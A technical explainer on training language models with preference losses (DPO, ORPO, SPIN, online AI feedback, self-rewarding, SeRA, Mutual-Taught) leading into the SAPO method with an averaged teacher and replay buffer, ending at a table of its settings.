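# Training language models on preferences without a fixed dataset of paired responses

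## Preference training and the fixed paired dataset

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. The developer takes pairs of responses to the same request, with the better one marked, and adjusts the model's weights so that text like the better response becomes more probable and text like the worse one less probable. Usually the developer collects all the pairs before training starts and doesn't change them afterwards. Newer methods generate responses during training. *Self-Augmented Preference Optimization* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces one such method, SAPO, in which a slowly changing copy of the model rewrites part of a good response to make the worse one.

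### Demonstrations and pairs

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Pre-training on web text teaches the model to continue documents well, which is a different skill from answering requests. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) starts to teach it to answer them. People write good responses to sample prompts, and training raises the probability of those responses token by token. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used SFT on about 13,000 prompts as the first step in turning OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

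Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has no term that directly lowers the probability of bad responses. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned a small model on only the better responses from a public dialogue dataset and found that the probabilities of the better and worse responses rose together. Good and bad answers to the same question share a topic and a format, and SFT raises the probability of whatever they share.

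Each record in a preference dataset holds a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. To get such records, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and asked them to rank between four and nine model responses per prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, so ranking takes less labor than comparing each pair separately. The contractors covered 33,000 prompts and agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a fair share of the labels in any such dataset are close calls or mistakes.

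A second language model can do the same job more cheaply. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) prompted Google's PaLM 2-L to pick the better of two responses. The model's picks matched human picks about 71% of the time, averaged over three tasks. The order of the two responses affects such a model's choice, so the paper ran every pair in both orders and averaged the scores.

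Developers often mix responses from different sources. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes starting with roughly a million conversations. For each one, the developers sampled five responses from their own SFT model and compared them with the existing responses, favoring the model's own in a tie. About 700,000 conversations remained after filtering.

### The DPO loss

The older method of improving a language model with pairs, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two steps. Developers first fit a reward model, a network that scores responses, to the pairs. They then use reinforcement learning to raise the language model's scores, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. RLHF's terms are still in use, including "policy" for the model being trained. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that one loss can replace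 both steps.

Their argument starts from the penalized problem, whose best solution has a known form. For a prompt $x$ and response $y$, the ideal policy is the starting model's probability times $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, divided by a normalizing term $Z(x)$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) + \log Z(x)\big].$$

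Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt. The standard Bradley–Terry model of preferences makes the chance that one response beats another a function of the difference between their rewards, and in that difference $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that needs only probabilities from two language models:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta_w - \beta\,\Delta_l\big), \qquad \Delta_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i|x)$$

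Here $y_w$ is the chosen response, $y_l$ is the rejected one, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. Each $\Delta$ is the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for a response and the reference model's. It measures how far the policy has moved from the reference on that response, and multiplying it by $\beta$ gives the response's implicit reward. The margin is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns the margin into the probability that the chosen response is preferred, and the negative logarithm makes the loss small when that probability is high.

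Before the first update, the policy and the reference are identical, so both log-ratios are 0, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response later has a log-ratio of +4 and the rejected one −2, the policy gives the chosen response about 55 times the probability the reference gives it, and the rejected response about a seventh. Over a response of 200 tokens, the 55-fold increase averages about 2% per token. With $\beta = 0.1$, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the margin is 0.1 × (4 − (−2)) = 0.6, $\sigma(0.6)$ is about 0.65, and the loss is about 0.44.

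With a larger $\beta$, the model can reach a low loss while changing less. At 0.5, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarization, the same log-ratios give a margin of 3 and a loss of about 0.05. The gradient for each pair is weighted by the probability that the implicit rewards assign to the wrong ordering. This weight falls from 0.5 to about 0.35 in the example, so pairs count for less as the model learns to order them correctly. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler objective without this weight, the model could degenerate into repeating a single word. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so values of −1 and −7 give the same loss as the example, 0.44, even though the chosen response has become less probable than it was at the start.

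ORPO, short for odds ratio preference optimization, needs no reference model. Hong and colleagues take the policy's (geometric) average per-token probability $P$ for each response, convert it to odds, $P/(1-P)$, and train on

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_w|x)}{\text{odds}(y_l|x)}\right),$$

where the first term is the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen response and $\lambda$ weights a penalty that shrinks as the chosen response's odds pull ahead. One training run thus does the work of SFT and preference training together, starting from a pre-trained model.

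### What a fixed dataset costs

Both losses require paired responses, which are expensive to collect. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, list the need for high-quality human comparisons among the main limits of RLHF because it scales poorly across domains. DPO removes the reward model but still needs the comparisons. Guo and colleagues point out that having people label new responses throughout a training run is usually impractical. Developers therefore reuse a dataset collected once, often a public one whose responses came from someone else's models.

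Reusing a fixed dataset creates a mismatch between the text the policy learns from and the text it produces. Guo and colleagues divide this mismatch into two shifts. An initial shift exists before training if a different model wrote the responses. A gradual shift develops as each update moves the policy away from its starting version, even if that version wrote every response. When the model behind a dataset is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune their own model on the chosen responses and use the result as the reference, which partly remedies the initial shift but does not address the gradual one.

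As a check, Guo and colleagues took responses by GPT-2 Large, had PaLM 2-S answer the same prompts, and measured the probability GPT-2 Large assigned to each set. It assigned clearly lower probability to PaLM's responses. The test involves two unrelated models and no training, so it is evidence for the initial shift only. The gradual shift happens because training changes the policy, but that does not show how much the shift hurts. *SVSR* (2026), a paper on models that reason about images, raises the practical concern that old pairs become less relevant to the policy's current weaknesses as it improves. For example, a rejected response may illustrate a mistake the policy no longer makes.

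*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) also gives a theoretical argument for collecting new pairs during training. Its analysis uses coverage, $C$, which roughly measures how hard it is to learn about the ideal policy from the responses a given model tends to write. Larger values are worse. Training only on pairs from the starting model requires, in the worst case, on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ pairs to reduce the error to $\varepsilon$. Drawing each new batch from the updated policy requires about $C \ln(1/\varepsilon)$, because every update makes the next batch more informative. For an error of 0.01, ignoring constants, $C$ is multiplied by 10,000 in the first case and by about 5 in the second.

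Those numbers come from a simplified linear model with an exact source of preference labels, and the lower bound assumes an unfavorable starting model. Kim and colleagues also construct a sampling scheme that is fixed in advance, mixed with the policy's own responses, and converges in two rounds, so data designed before training can be very useful. The larger caveat for methods like SAPO is that the fast learner in this theory gets a fresh, correct label on every new pair, and correct labels are harder to get than new responses. In experiments, fresh responses mostly outperform fixed ones, by margins that vary a good deal with the setting.

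### Offline or online, off-policy or on-policy

"Offline" and "online" refer to when the responses are generated, while the similar-sounding "off-policy" and "on-policy" refer to which model generated them.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, treat the first distinction as a matter of degree. In their setup, the model that generates responses receives the policy's latest weights every $s$ training updates. Offline training has $s = \infty$, so generation happens only once, before the first update. Online training has $s = 1$. Values in between are semi-online, and they tried 5, 10 and 100. Separately, they either froze the reference model in the DPO loss or updated it along with the generator.

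The second distinction is binary. Data is on-policy if the current policy generated it and off-policy if any other model did, including an earlier version of the policy. With $s = 10$, a batch is on-policy immediately after a refresh, and its staleness (its age in updates) can reach nine just before the next one.

The two distinctions combine freely, as these cases show.

| | Current policy wrote the responses | Another model or an older copy wrote them |
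|---|---|---|
| **Offline** | Only at the first update, and only if the policy's starting version wrote the dataset | DPO on a public dataset |
| **Semi-online** | The first update after each refresh | The remaining updates until the next refresh |
| **Online** | Guo and colleagues' method, with two new responses and a new label at each step | Asynchronous RLHF; SAPO |

People tend to overlook the bottom right cell, which holds methods that are online but off-policy. *Faster, More Efficient RLHF through Off-Policy Asynchronous Learning* separates generation from training so that both run at once. The method is online because new responses keep arriving, but the policy has changed by the time it trains on them. SAPO is also in this cell, because an averaged copy of the policy generates its responses.

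Published usage is looser than this. Guo and colleagues include the current policy in their definition of online learning, which makes "online" nearly the same as "on-policy", though they allow that online training could in principle be off-policy. Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, divide only online methods into on-policy and off-policy. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) counts output from a recent checkpoint as on-policy even when the developer generates all of it before training. Yin and colleagues define offline learning as learning without new human labels or an outside reward model, so SAPO itself counts as offline. A claim that "on-policy data helps" can therefore mean several things, and checking the value of $s$ is usually the quickest way to find out which.

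### Replay buffers and target networks

SAPO takes two techniques from deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from the results of its actions. The first is the replay buffer, a store of past experience from which training draws random batches. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) credits the idea to Lin in 1992. It became widely known through DQN, a deep Q-network that learned to play seven Atari games from screen images in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013). DQN's buffer held the last million frames.

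Consecutive frames of a game look almost the same, and drawing randomly from a buffer of past experiences breaks up that correlation. Each experience can also be used for many updates. The problem most relevant to language models was a feedback loop. If the network currently rates moving left as the best action, the new data comes mostly from the left side of the screen, and training only on that data can trap the network in a poor strategy or make it diverge. The buffer averages the data over many earlier versions of the player. This makes learning off-policy, so Mnih and colleagues chose Q-learning, which can learn from off-policy data.

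The second device, the target network, deals with a different instability. DQN learns to predict the future score from each action, and its training target is the immediate reward plus its own prediction for the next screen. Every update therefore moves the target too, whereas in supervised learning, as Mnih and colleagues noted, targets stay fixed. The 2015 version of DQN added a second copy of the network to compute the targets and refreshed it only at long intervals. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), a method for continuous actions such as steering, instead moved the copy a small step toward the current weights at every update, making it an exponential moving average. *FlowDPG* (2026), a method for robot manipulation, still keeps averaged copies of its value networks, alongside separate buffers for offline and online data.

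The feedback loop also exists in preference training once the policy generates its own data, but the moving target is a looser analogy. In DQN, the slow copy supplies a number that the network must match, whereas in SAPO it generates the rejected response in each pair, and the DPO loss contains no prediction of its own future value. Target networks made training more stable on Atari, which is a reason to try an averaged copy on language models but weak evidence that it will work there.

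Such a copy is often called a teacher, but the word has a second meaning in this literature. *SVSR* uses it for the strong outside model that grades its responses. Yin and colleagues call GPT-4 a teacher and their own averaged copy the "EMA model". From here on, "teacher" means a delayed or averaged copy of the policy that generates responses or training targets, and "judge" means a separate model that grades responses.

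### The benchmarks

Four tests recur in the evaluation of these methods, among them all the results for SAPO.

| Benchmark | What the model does | How it earns a score |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | Answers single requests | GPT-4 Turbo chooses between its answer and one by GPT-4; the result is a win rate, often with a correction for length |
| MT-Bench | Holds conversations of more than one turn, with hard questions | GPT-4 grades the answers out of ten |
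| IFEval | Follows 541 prompts with checkable instructions of 25 types, such as a length limit or a set format | A program checks compliance |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | Takes six tests: ARC (school science), GSM8K (arithmetic word problems), HellaSwag and Winogrande (common sense), MMLU (academic subjects), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | Comparison with known answers |

AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench come closest to measuring what preference training is meant to improve, but they depend on a judge model with its own biases. Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4 favored longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. Against the same competitor, human raters preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time and GPT-4 only 47%. When GPT-4 was also asked to consider concision, its figure rose to 54%. Changing the judge can have a larger effect. Lanchantin and colleagues scored one online DPO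 model on AlpacaEval 2 with two versions of GPT-4 as judge and got length-controlled win rates of 83% and 60%. The two judges broadly agreed on which training methods were better, so comparisons under a single judge are far more reliable than an isolated win rate.

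## Deciding where the responses and the label come from

A judge can help train a model as well as score it afterwards. A fixed dataset supplies the better response, the worse response and the judgment that ranks them. Methods that generate some or all of these during training still need some outside data.

| What training generates | Better response | Worse response | What ranks them | Outside data still needed |
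|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fixed pairs) | Dataset | Dataset | People or a judge, before training | Prompts with labeled pairs |
| The rejected response | Dataset | Policy, or a copy of it | An assumption that the given response is better | Prompts with good responses |
| Both responses | Policy | Policy | A judge or a fixed reward model | Prompts and a capable judge |
| Both responses and a grade | Policy | Policy | The policy, following a written rubric | A few thousand good responses and some graded examples |
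| Both responses and an implicit reward | Policy | Policy | The policy's log-ratios to a reference model | Labeled pairs for the first round |
| Both responses and new data for the reward model | Policy | Policy | A reward model that changes along with the policy | Prompts and a reward model already trained on comparisons |

The choice also determines what limits the final model. The limit is the quality of the better responses if a dataset supplies them, but if the policy writes both responses, it is how well the labeler can tell them apart.

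### Generating only the rejected response

Many developers have good responses but no comparisons, since that is what an SFT dataset contains. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, built pairs from such a dataset by assuming that the given response is always better than the policy's own. Their method, SPIN, works in rounds:

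1. The current model writes one response to every prompt in the dataset.
2. Each given response becomes the chosen one in a pair, and the model's response becomes the rejected one.
3. The model trains on all the pairs.
4. The trained model replaces the old one as both the generator and the reference model, and the next round begins.

For a given response $y$ and a response $y'$ from $\pi_t$, the model at the start of round $t$, the loss is

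$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}} = \ell\left(\lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y'|x)}{\pi_t(y'|x)}\right), \qquad \ell(z) = \log(1+e^{-z}).$$

This is the DPO loss with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$ and a reference model that changes every round. The theory allows other convex, decreasing functions for $\ell$. Chen and colleagues avoided a linear function because it has no lower bound, so training could keep reducing the loss forever by pushing the probability of the generated responses toward zero.

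The experiment started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had already gone through SFT on UltraChat, a set of about 200,000 conversations, and used 50,000 prompts sampled from the same set. The paper describes the chosen responses as human data, but OpenAI's Turbo models wrote them, so the experiment tested how well one model could imitate another.

The first round used 50,000 pairs. Each later round combined 50,000 new pairs with the 50,000 from the round before. Two passes over the data at 64 pairs per batch come to about 1,560 updates in the first round and 3,125 in each later round. SPIN is thus semi-online with very long gaps between refreshes. By the end of the last round, half of its rejected responses were more than 6,000 updates old.

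The average score on the Open LLM Leaderboard rose from 58.14 to 60.80 after one round, then to 62.12, 62.97 and 63.16. A DPO model from the same starting point, trained on about 62,000 pairs labeled by GPT-4, scored 61.31. Another pass of ordinary SFT on UltraChat lowered the average to 57.23, so the rejected responses contributed to the gain. MT-Bench rose from 5.94 to 6.78 over the first three rounds. Most of the leaderboard gain came from two tests, GSM8K (27 to 39) and TruthfulQA (44 to 55), while MMLU fell by about a point. UltraChat is a set of general conversations, so the arithmetic gain probably reflects ability the model already had.

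In one of the paper's examples, the model learned to add a disclaimer more reliably than it learned to leave out doubtful figures. Asked how commuters in Southampton travel, the starting model gave precise percentages that it had probably made up. The given response opened with a disclaimer about having no current data, and after one round the model did the same and left out the percentages. Two rounds later, on a similar question about the town of Horsham, it opened with the disclaimer but then quoted growth forecasts to a tenth of a percent from a supposed 2019 report.

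### Why self-play stops at its data

Chen and colleagues prove that no update can lower SPIN's average loss once the policy's responses have the same distribution as the given ones. Any two responses A and B are then as likely to appear with A chosen as with B chosen. An update that favors A lowers the loss in the first case and, because $\ell$ is convex, raises it by at least as much in the second. The average loss therefore can't fall below 0.69, its value with no update, when the margin is zero. A policy that matches the distribution also reproduces its faults, so if 5% of the given responses contain an error, 5% of the policy's do too.

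With the logistic loss and a flexible enough model, each round's exact solution is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y|x) \propto \pi_t(y|x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)}\right)^{1/\lambda},$$

where $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of the given responses. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and the dataset favors the first 80% of the time while the policy is split evenly. With $\lambda = 1$, one round takes the policy to exactly 80%. With $\lambda = 5$ it gets to about 57%. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the value in most of the experiments, the exact solution overshoots to nearly 100%. Real training presumably avoids this because two passes at a low learning rate end well short of the exact solution.

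SPIN's gains shrank each round, from 2.66 points to 1.32, 0.85 and 0.19. SPIN may have been approaching the limit, but Chen and colleagues also cut the peak learning rate to a fifth for the last two rounds and raised $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 5 for the final one, and both changes make updates smaller whatever the data. When they trained the model from the last SPIN round with DPO on the GPT-4-labeled pairs, the average rose to 64.05, with a gain of about five points on TruthfulQA, so the model could still improve when it got information that the original responses lacked.

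Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, explain the limit in more general terms. They show that SPIN is a form of adversarial imitation learning, an approach that has long been in use for training robots from demonstrations. It is a game between two players. A reward player looks for a scoring function $r$ that gives high scores to the expert's behavior and low scores to the learner's. A policy player changes the learner to raise its scores. With $\pi^*$ as the expert, the game is

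$$\max_r \min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[h\big(\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)]\big) - \psi(r)\Big],$$

where $h$ is a non-decreasing function and $\psi$ is a penalty that keeps the scores under control.

In the simplest version, $h$ leaves its input unchanged and scores must stay between $-R$ and $R$. The best scoring function then gives $R$ to every response that the expert produces more often than the learner, and $-R$ to every response that the expert produces less often. The gap in average score is proportional to the total variation distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, so it is zero only when the learner's distribution matches the expert's. SPIN's logistic loss leads to a different measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but the target is still the expert's distribution. SPIN needs only one network because the score is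 the policy's implicit reward relative to the previous round's model.

A better loss can therefore make self-play faster or more stable, but it can't raise the ceiling, which depends on what the policy imitates. SAPO has the same ceiling because its chosen responses also come from a dataset. Li and colleagues extend the argument to methods in which a judge or another source of preferences ranks the policy's own responses. These methods imitate the distribution that the preferences imply. The labeler therefore sets their ceiling, and it may be able to recognize a response better than any in the dataset.

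The proof assumes that the model can represent the expert's behavior exactly. Its guarantee covers the average of the policies from all rounds, although developers keep only the last one. The bound on the remaining gap shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. Experiments with three or four rounds are far from the conditions the theory describes. The ceiling comes from the target of the game, so it does not depend on how fast the gap shrinks.

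A more immediate problem is that on some prompts the given response is no better than the model's, or is partly worse, as Li and colleagues point out. The loss then trains the policy away from good answers. *SeRA* (Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues, 2025) describes SPIN's assumption that the given response is better as very limiting.

Li and colleagues' experiments suggest this matters with newer models. They ran SPIN on 50,000 UltraChat examples with two Qwen3 models and an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B. After three rounds, SPIN's average over four leaderboard tests was within 0.2 points of plain SFT's on all three models. Their variant, SPIF, keeps the implicit rewards bounded by training them toward fixed values, one for given responses and one for generated ones. It beat SPIN by 0.7 to 1.9 points. Qwen3 is much newer than the models that wrote UltraChat, so its responses may often be better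 than the given ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because the older Mistral-7B shows the same pattern.

Human judgment enters this kind of training only through the choice of the given responses. The method suits a developer whose responses are clearly better than the policy's, for example because experts or a much stronger model wrote them. This is worth checking first by having graders compare a few hundred given responses with the policy's own, without knowing which is which.

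### Generating both responses for a judge to rank

A developer with many prompts but no good responses can let the policy write both responses in each pair. In online AI feedback, Guo and colleagues' method, the policy writes two responses to a prompt at every step, the judge picks one, and the policy takes one DPO step on the labeled pair. The update treats the responses and the label as fixed data, so it doesn't have to account for how the policy's weights affected them. Guo and colleagues took their prompts from existing preference datasets. They saw the policy's behavior change visibly after about 2,000 steps, or 256,000 samples at their batch size, which is far more than people could label during a run.

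The policy was PaLM 2-XS and the judge was PaLM 2-L, the smallest and largest of the three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 in the experiments. Human raters compared this online model with an offline one, the same model trained with ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset. On summarization, they preferred the online model in 64% of cases and the offline one in 8%, and called the rest ties. The figures were 59% against 20% on a helpfulness task and 60% against 4% on harmlessness. Two other preference losses, IPO and SLiC, gave similar results on summarization. In automatic evaluation, the offline model's win rate dropped sharply after about 3,500 steps, which Guo and colleagues attribute to overfitting, while the online model's kept rising.

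These comparisons changed both the responses and the source of the labels. The offline model learned from human labels on old responses, and the online model learned from PaLM 2-L's labels on new ones. A further experiment on the summarization task partly separates the two effects by varying the size of the labeling model. In Gemini Pro's evaluation, the online model beat the offline one 82% of the time when PaLM 2-L supplied the labels, 47% with the mid-sized PaLM 2-S, and 36% with a labeling model the same size as the policy. Human raters saw a smaller difference in that last case, scoring the online model 3.41 out of 5 and the offline one 3.46. New responses alone were not enough for the online model to win on this task, and much of its advantage in the earlier comparisons came from using a labeling model larger than the policy.

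Still, a judge weaker than the policy can be useful. On the helpfulness task, Guo and colleagues trained PaLM 2-S with labels from the smaller PaLM 2-XS, and the trained model beat offline DPO 59% of the time. They argue that choosing between two responses is easier than writing a good one. With PaLM 2-L as judge, the win rate was 89%.

A fixed reward model can replace the judge, but it did worse when Guo and colleagues tested it. Using the same online method, the version with a reward model trained in advance won less than 30% of comparisons against the version with PaLM 2-L. They suspect that the reward model becomes less accurate as the policy starts writing responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. A general-purpose judge isn't fitted to a preference dataset of this kind, although it has weaknesses of its own.

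A developer can also change what a judge rewards without collecting new labels. When Guo and colleagues told PaLM 2-L to prefer helpful and very short responses, the average length of the policy's responses fell from about 120 tokens to 40. Human ratings of their quality also fell, from 4.08 to 3.26, which was slightly above the model's score of 3.19 before preference training. Human judgment therefore enters through the judge's instructions as well as the data used to train both models.

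This method suits developers who have plenty of realistic prompts and a judge that is clearly better than chance at ranking the policy's current outputs. The judge may stop meeting this standard during training, because the differences between responses become harder to judge as the responses improve. Guo and colleagues also did not test how well the method works with policies much larger than the ones they used. A developer with a very strong judge could instead ask it to write the good responses, and would then face the earlier choice between SFT and self-play.

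### Letting the policy grade itself

An outside judge can be expensive. Ko and colleagues cite one project that spent $34,000 on labels from GPT-4. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) avoided that cost by having the policy grade its own responses, so that its grading could improve along with its writing.

They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, a model from Meta, on 3,200 good responses from Open Assistant, a public dataset in which people wrote and ranked the responses. To teach it to grade, they asked a fine-tuned copy to score other Open Assistant responses and give its reasons. They kept a graded example only if the scores put the responses in the same order as the human ranking, which left 1,630 examples for training. Each round then went as follows:

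1. A separate, fixed model wrote new prompts in the style of the original ones.
2. The policy wrote four responses to each prompt.
3. The policy scored each response from 0 to 5 using a written rubric, three times, and the scores were averaged.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses became a pair, unless their scores were equal.
5. The policy trained on the pairs with DPO.

The first DPO round used 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.9% before DPO to 15.4% after the first round and 20.4% after the second. These win rates are not corrected for length, and the average response became 2.3 times as long, which probably accounts for part of the gain. Blind comparisons on 50 prompts also favored the later models, though the paper's authors did the grading. But the MT-Bench score for math, code and reasoning rose only from 3.83 to 4.17, and accuracy on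 GSM8K fell from 60% to 58%. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also describes existing self-rewarding methods as poor at mathematics, and has the model grade individual steps of a solution instead.

The policy became a better grader, mostly because of the human data. Before the policy was trained on any graded examples, its scores agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of held-out pairs. Training on the 1,630 examples raised this to 78.7%, and the two rounds of DPO added three more points, to 81.7%. The wording of the rubric mattered even more. With a different five-point rubric, the same model's agreement before training on the graded examples was only 26.6%.

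The human input is small but important. It includes the 3,200 responses, the rankings behind the graded examples, and the rubric. It also indirectly includes the more than a million human annotations Meta used to train Llama 2-Chat, the model that wrote the new prompts. Later work also uses outside help. For a self-rewarding comparison model, *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes having a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model score existing preference pairs and keeping only the scores that agreed with the labels.

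Yuan and colleagues expect the improvement to level off, and they tried only three versions of one model. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives a simplified theory that helps explain why the improvement might stop. In this theory, the self-reward is the log-probability that the current policy gives a response, and the next policy is trained so that its log-ratios match the differences in that reward. If they match exactly, each response's new probability is proportional to the square of its old one. A policy split 60–40 between two answers moves to about 69–31 after one round and 84–16 after two. This helps if the more likely answer is the better one, but otherwise it reinforces the mistake. Grading with a rubric can do better, because a model may detect faults in text it was quite likely to generate.

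Self-grading works best when the model is large and already follows grading instructions well, a few thousand good human examples are available, and the tasks are open-ended, such as writing. For a small model, or for mathematics, an outside judge or a program that checks answers is a safer source of labels.

### Keeping the labels reliable as the policy changes

Training changes the responses that need to be ranked, whatever the source of the labels. A fixed reward model therefore becomes outdated. A policy that grades its own responses does update, but its grading may not improve as quickly as its writing. SeRA and Mutual-Taught address this problem in different ways.

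SeRA (self-reviewing and alignment) starts from an ordinary preference dataset and uses the margin from the DPO loss, without the factor $\beta$, to measure how strongly the policy favors one response over another. It doesn't ask the policy to grade responses in words, which Ko and colleagues argue works only in models that follow instructions well enough.

SeRA's first round is plain DPO on the whole dataset. In later rounds, it keeps only the original pairs with the highest margins. It also samples several new responses to each prompt, pairs the one with the highest implicit reward with the one with the lowest, and keeps the new pairs with the widest margins. The policy trains on both sets, with its previous version as the reference model. The implicit reward combines versions of the policy from several rounds so that the labels depend less on any one version.

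Dropping the low-margin pairs is meant to remove mislabeled and ambiguous ones, from which a model tends to learn shortcuts such as preferring longer responses. Ko and colleagues tested this step separately on TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, by comparing four ways of selecting data. Selecting by margin produced implicit rewards that correlated least with response length, and they correlated with GPT-4's scores as strongly as those from any other method. Selecting pairs by GPT-4's own scores did not remove the length bias.

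SeRA's weakness is that it favors pairs whose labels the policy already agrees with. The low-margin pairs it discards may be mislabeled, but they may also be correct and hard. The new pairs have no outside label, so any error in the implicit reward goes directly into the training data. Human judgment comes from the original dataset, and later rounds extend it to new responses. SeRA is therefore a reasonable choice for a developer who already has labeled pairs, especially noisy ones, and a model too small to grade its own responses.

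*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) keeps a separate reward model and updates it between rounds of policy training. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, the reward model ranks them, and the policy trains on the resulting pairs with DPO. Then the old and new policies each answer a fresh set of prompts. The method assumes that the new policy's response is better and trains the reward model on those pairs. The updated reward model ranks responses in the next round.

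The assumption fails if a round of training has made the policy worse, so Shi and colleagues add two safeguards. They save several versions of the policy during each round and keep the one that most often beats the previous round's policy on a validation set, or stop if none improves enough. They also discard a pair when the current reward model scores the old policy's response much higher than the new one's. They keep pairs where the old response scores only slightly higher, to prevent the reward model from fitting the new policy too closely.

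They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used about 60,000 prompts. Two rounds of policy training, with one reward-model update in between, raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 23.1% to 54.1%. Three rounds of DPO on the policy's own responses, without updating the reward model, reached 47.2%. Meta-Rewarding, an extension of self-rewarding in which the model also evaluates its own judgments, reached 37.5% from the same starting model. At this size, a separate reward model was a much better labeler than the policy itself, and updating the reward model helped further.

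Both safeguards rely on the reward model they are supposed to protect. If the reward model overrates confident-sounding answers, for example, DPO teaches the policy to write more of them. The reward model then scores the new policy as an improvement and is trained to prefer its answers. Benchmark scores assigned by GPT-4 are evidence that this effect did not dominate over two rounds, but GPT-4 may share some of the same biases. People contributed no new labels during training, and their judgment enters through the comparisons used to train the original reward model. A developer who has a good reward model and many unlabeled prompts can use Mutual-Taught as it stands, preferably with a small set of fresh human comparisons held back to check the reward model after each update.

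## Running the loop with an averaged teacher and a replay buffer

Like SPIN, SAPO always treats the dataset's response as the better one, so it has no labeler that could become unreliable. SPIN generates all its rejected responses before each round of training, whereas SAPO alternates between generating a few and training on a few. To make a rejected response, SAPO regenerates only a segment of the dataset's response, which takes less time than generating a whole new one.

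Two methods unrelated to this one share the acronym SAPO. Swift's *Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization (SAPO)* documents a reinforcement-learning method that softens the effect of off-policy updates, and Gensyn uses the acronym for a 2025 method of training many models collectively.

### One pass through the loop

Training starts with the policy, a teacher that is an exact copy of it, and an empty replay buffer. Each step of Yin and colleagues' algorithm then goes as follows:

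1. Draw a small batch of prompts from the dataset, each with its good response.
2. Pick a random point in each response. The text before that point is segment A, the next 256 tokens are segment B, and the rest is segment C.
3. Give the teacher the prompt and A, and let it write a replacement for B. This replacement is B′.
4. Join A, B′ and C to make the rejected response. The original response is the chosen one.
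5. Store the pair in the buffer. When the buffer is full, the oldest pair drops out.
6. Draw a random batch of pairs from the buffer.
7. Compute the DPO or ORPO loss on the batch and update the policy.
8. Move the teacher toward the policy by setting its weights to $\alpha\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{policy}}$, where $\alpha$ is the decay.

In step 6, the chance of selecting a pair is inversely proportional to the number of batches that have already included it. A pair that has been used four times is half as likely to be selected as one that has been used twice.

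The paper is inconsistent about step 3. In the main text and the diagram, the teacher receives the prompt and A, while in the pseudocode it also receives B. This matters because a language model continues whatever text it receives. A teacher given B would probably write what comes after it, and the rejected response would then skip from A to something like C. With only the prompt and A, the teacher has to write its own version of B, which Yin and colleagues describe as the aim. Anyone reimplementing SAPO should check which input the released code uses.

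Yin and colleagues trained on Distilabel-Capybara, a set of about 7,600 multi-turn conversations. The last assistant message counts as the response and everything before it as the prompt. Several language models wrote the responses, and GPT-4 Turbo assessed them. SAPO ignores the rejected responses but still benefits from the assessments used to select the chosen ones. A developer whose good responses were not selected this way may see smaller gains.

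The main experiments used these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Length of segment B | 256 tokens |
| Size of the replay buffer | 2,000 pairs |
| Decay | 0.5 |
| Teacher updates | Every two steps |
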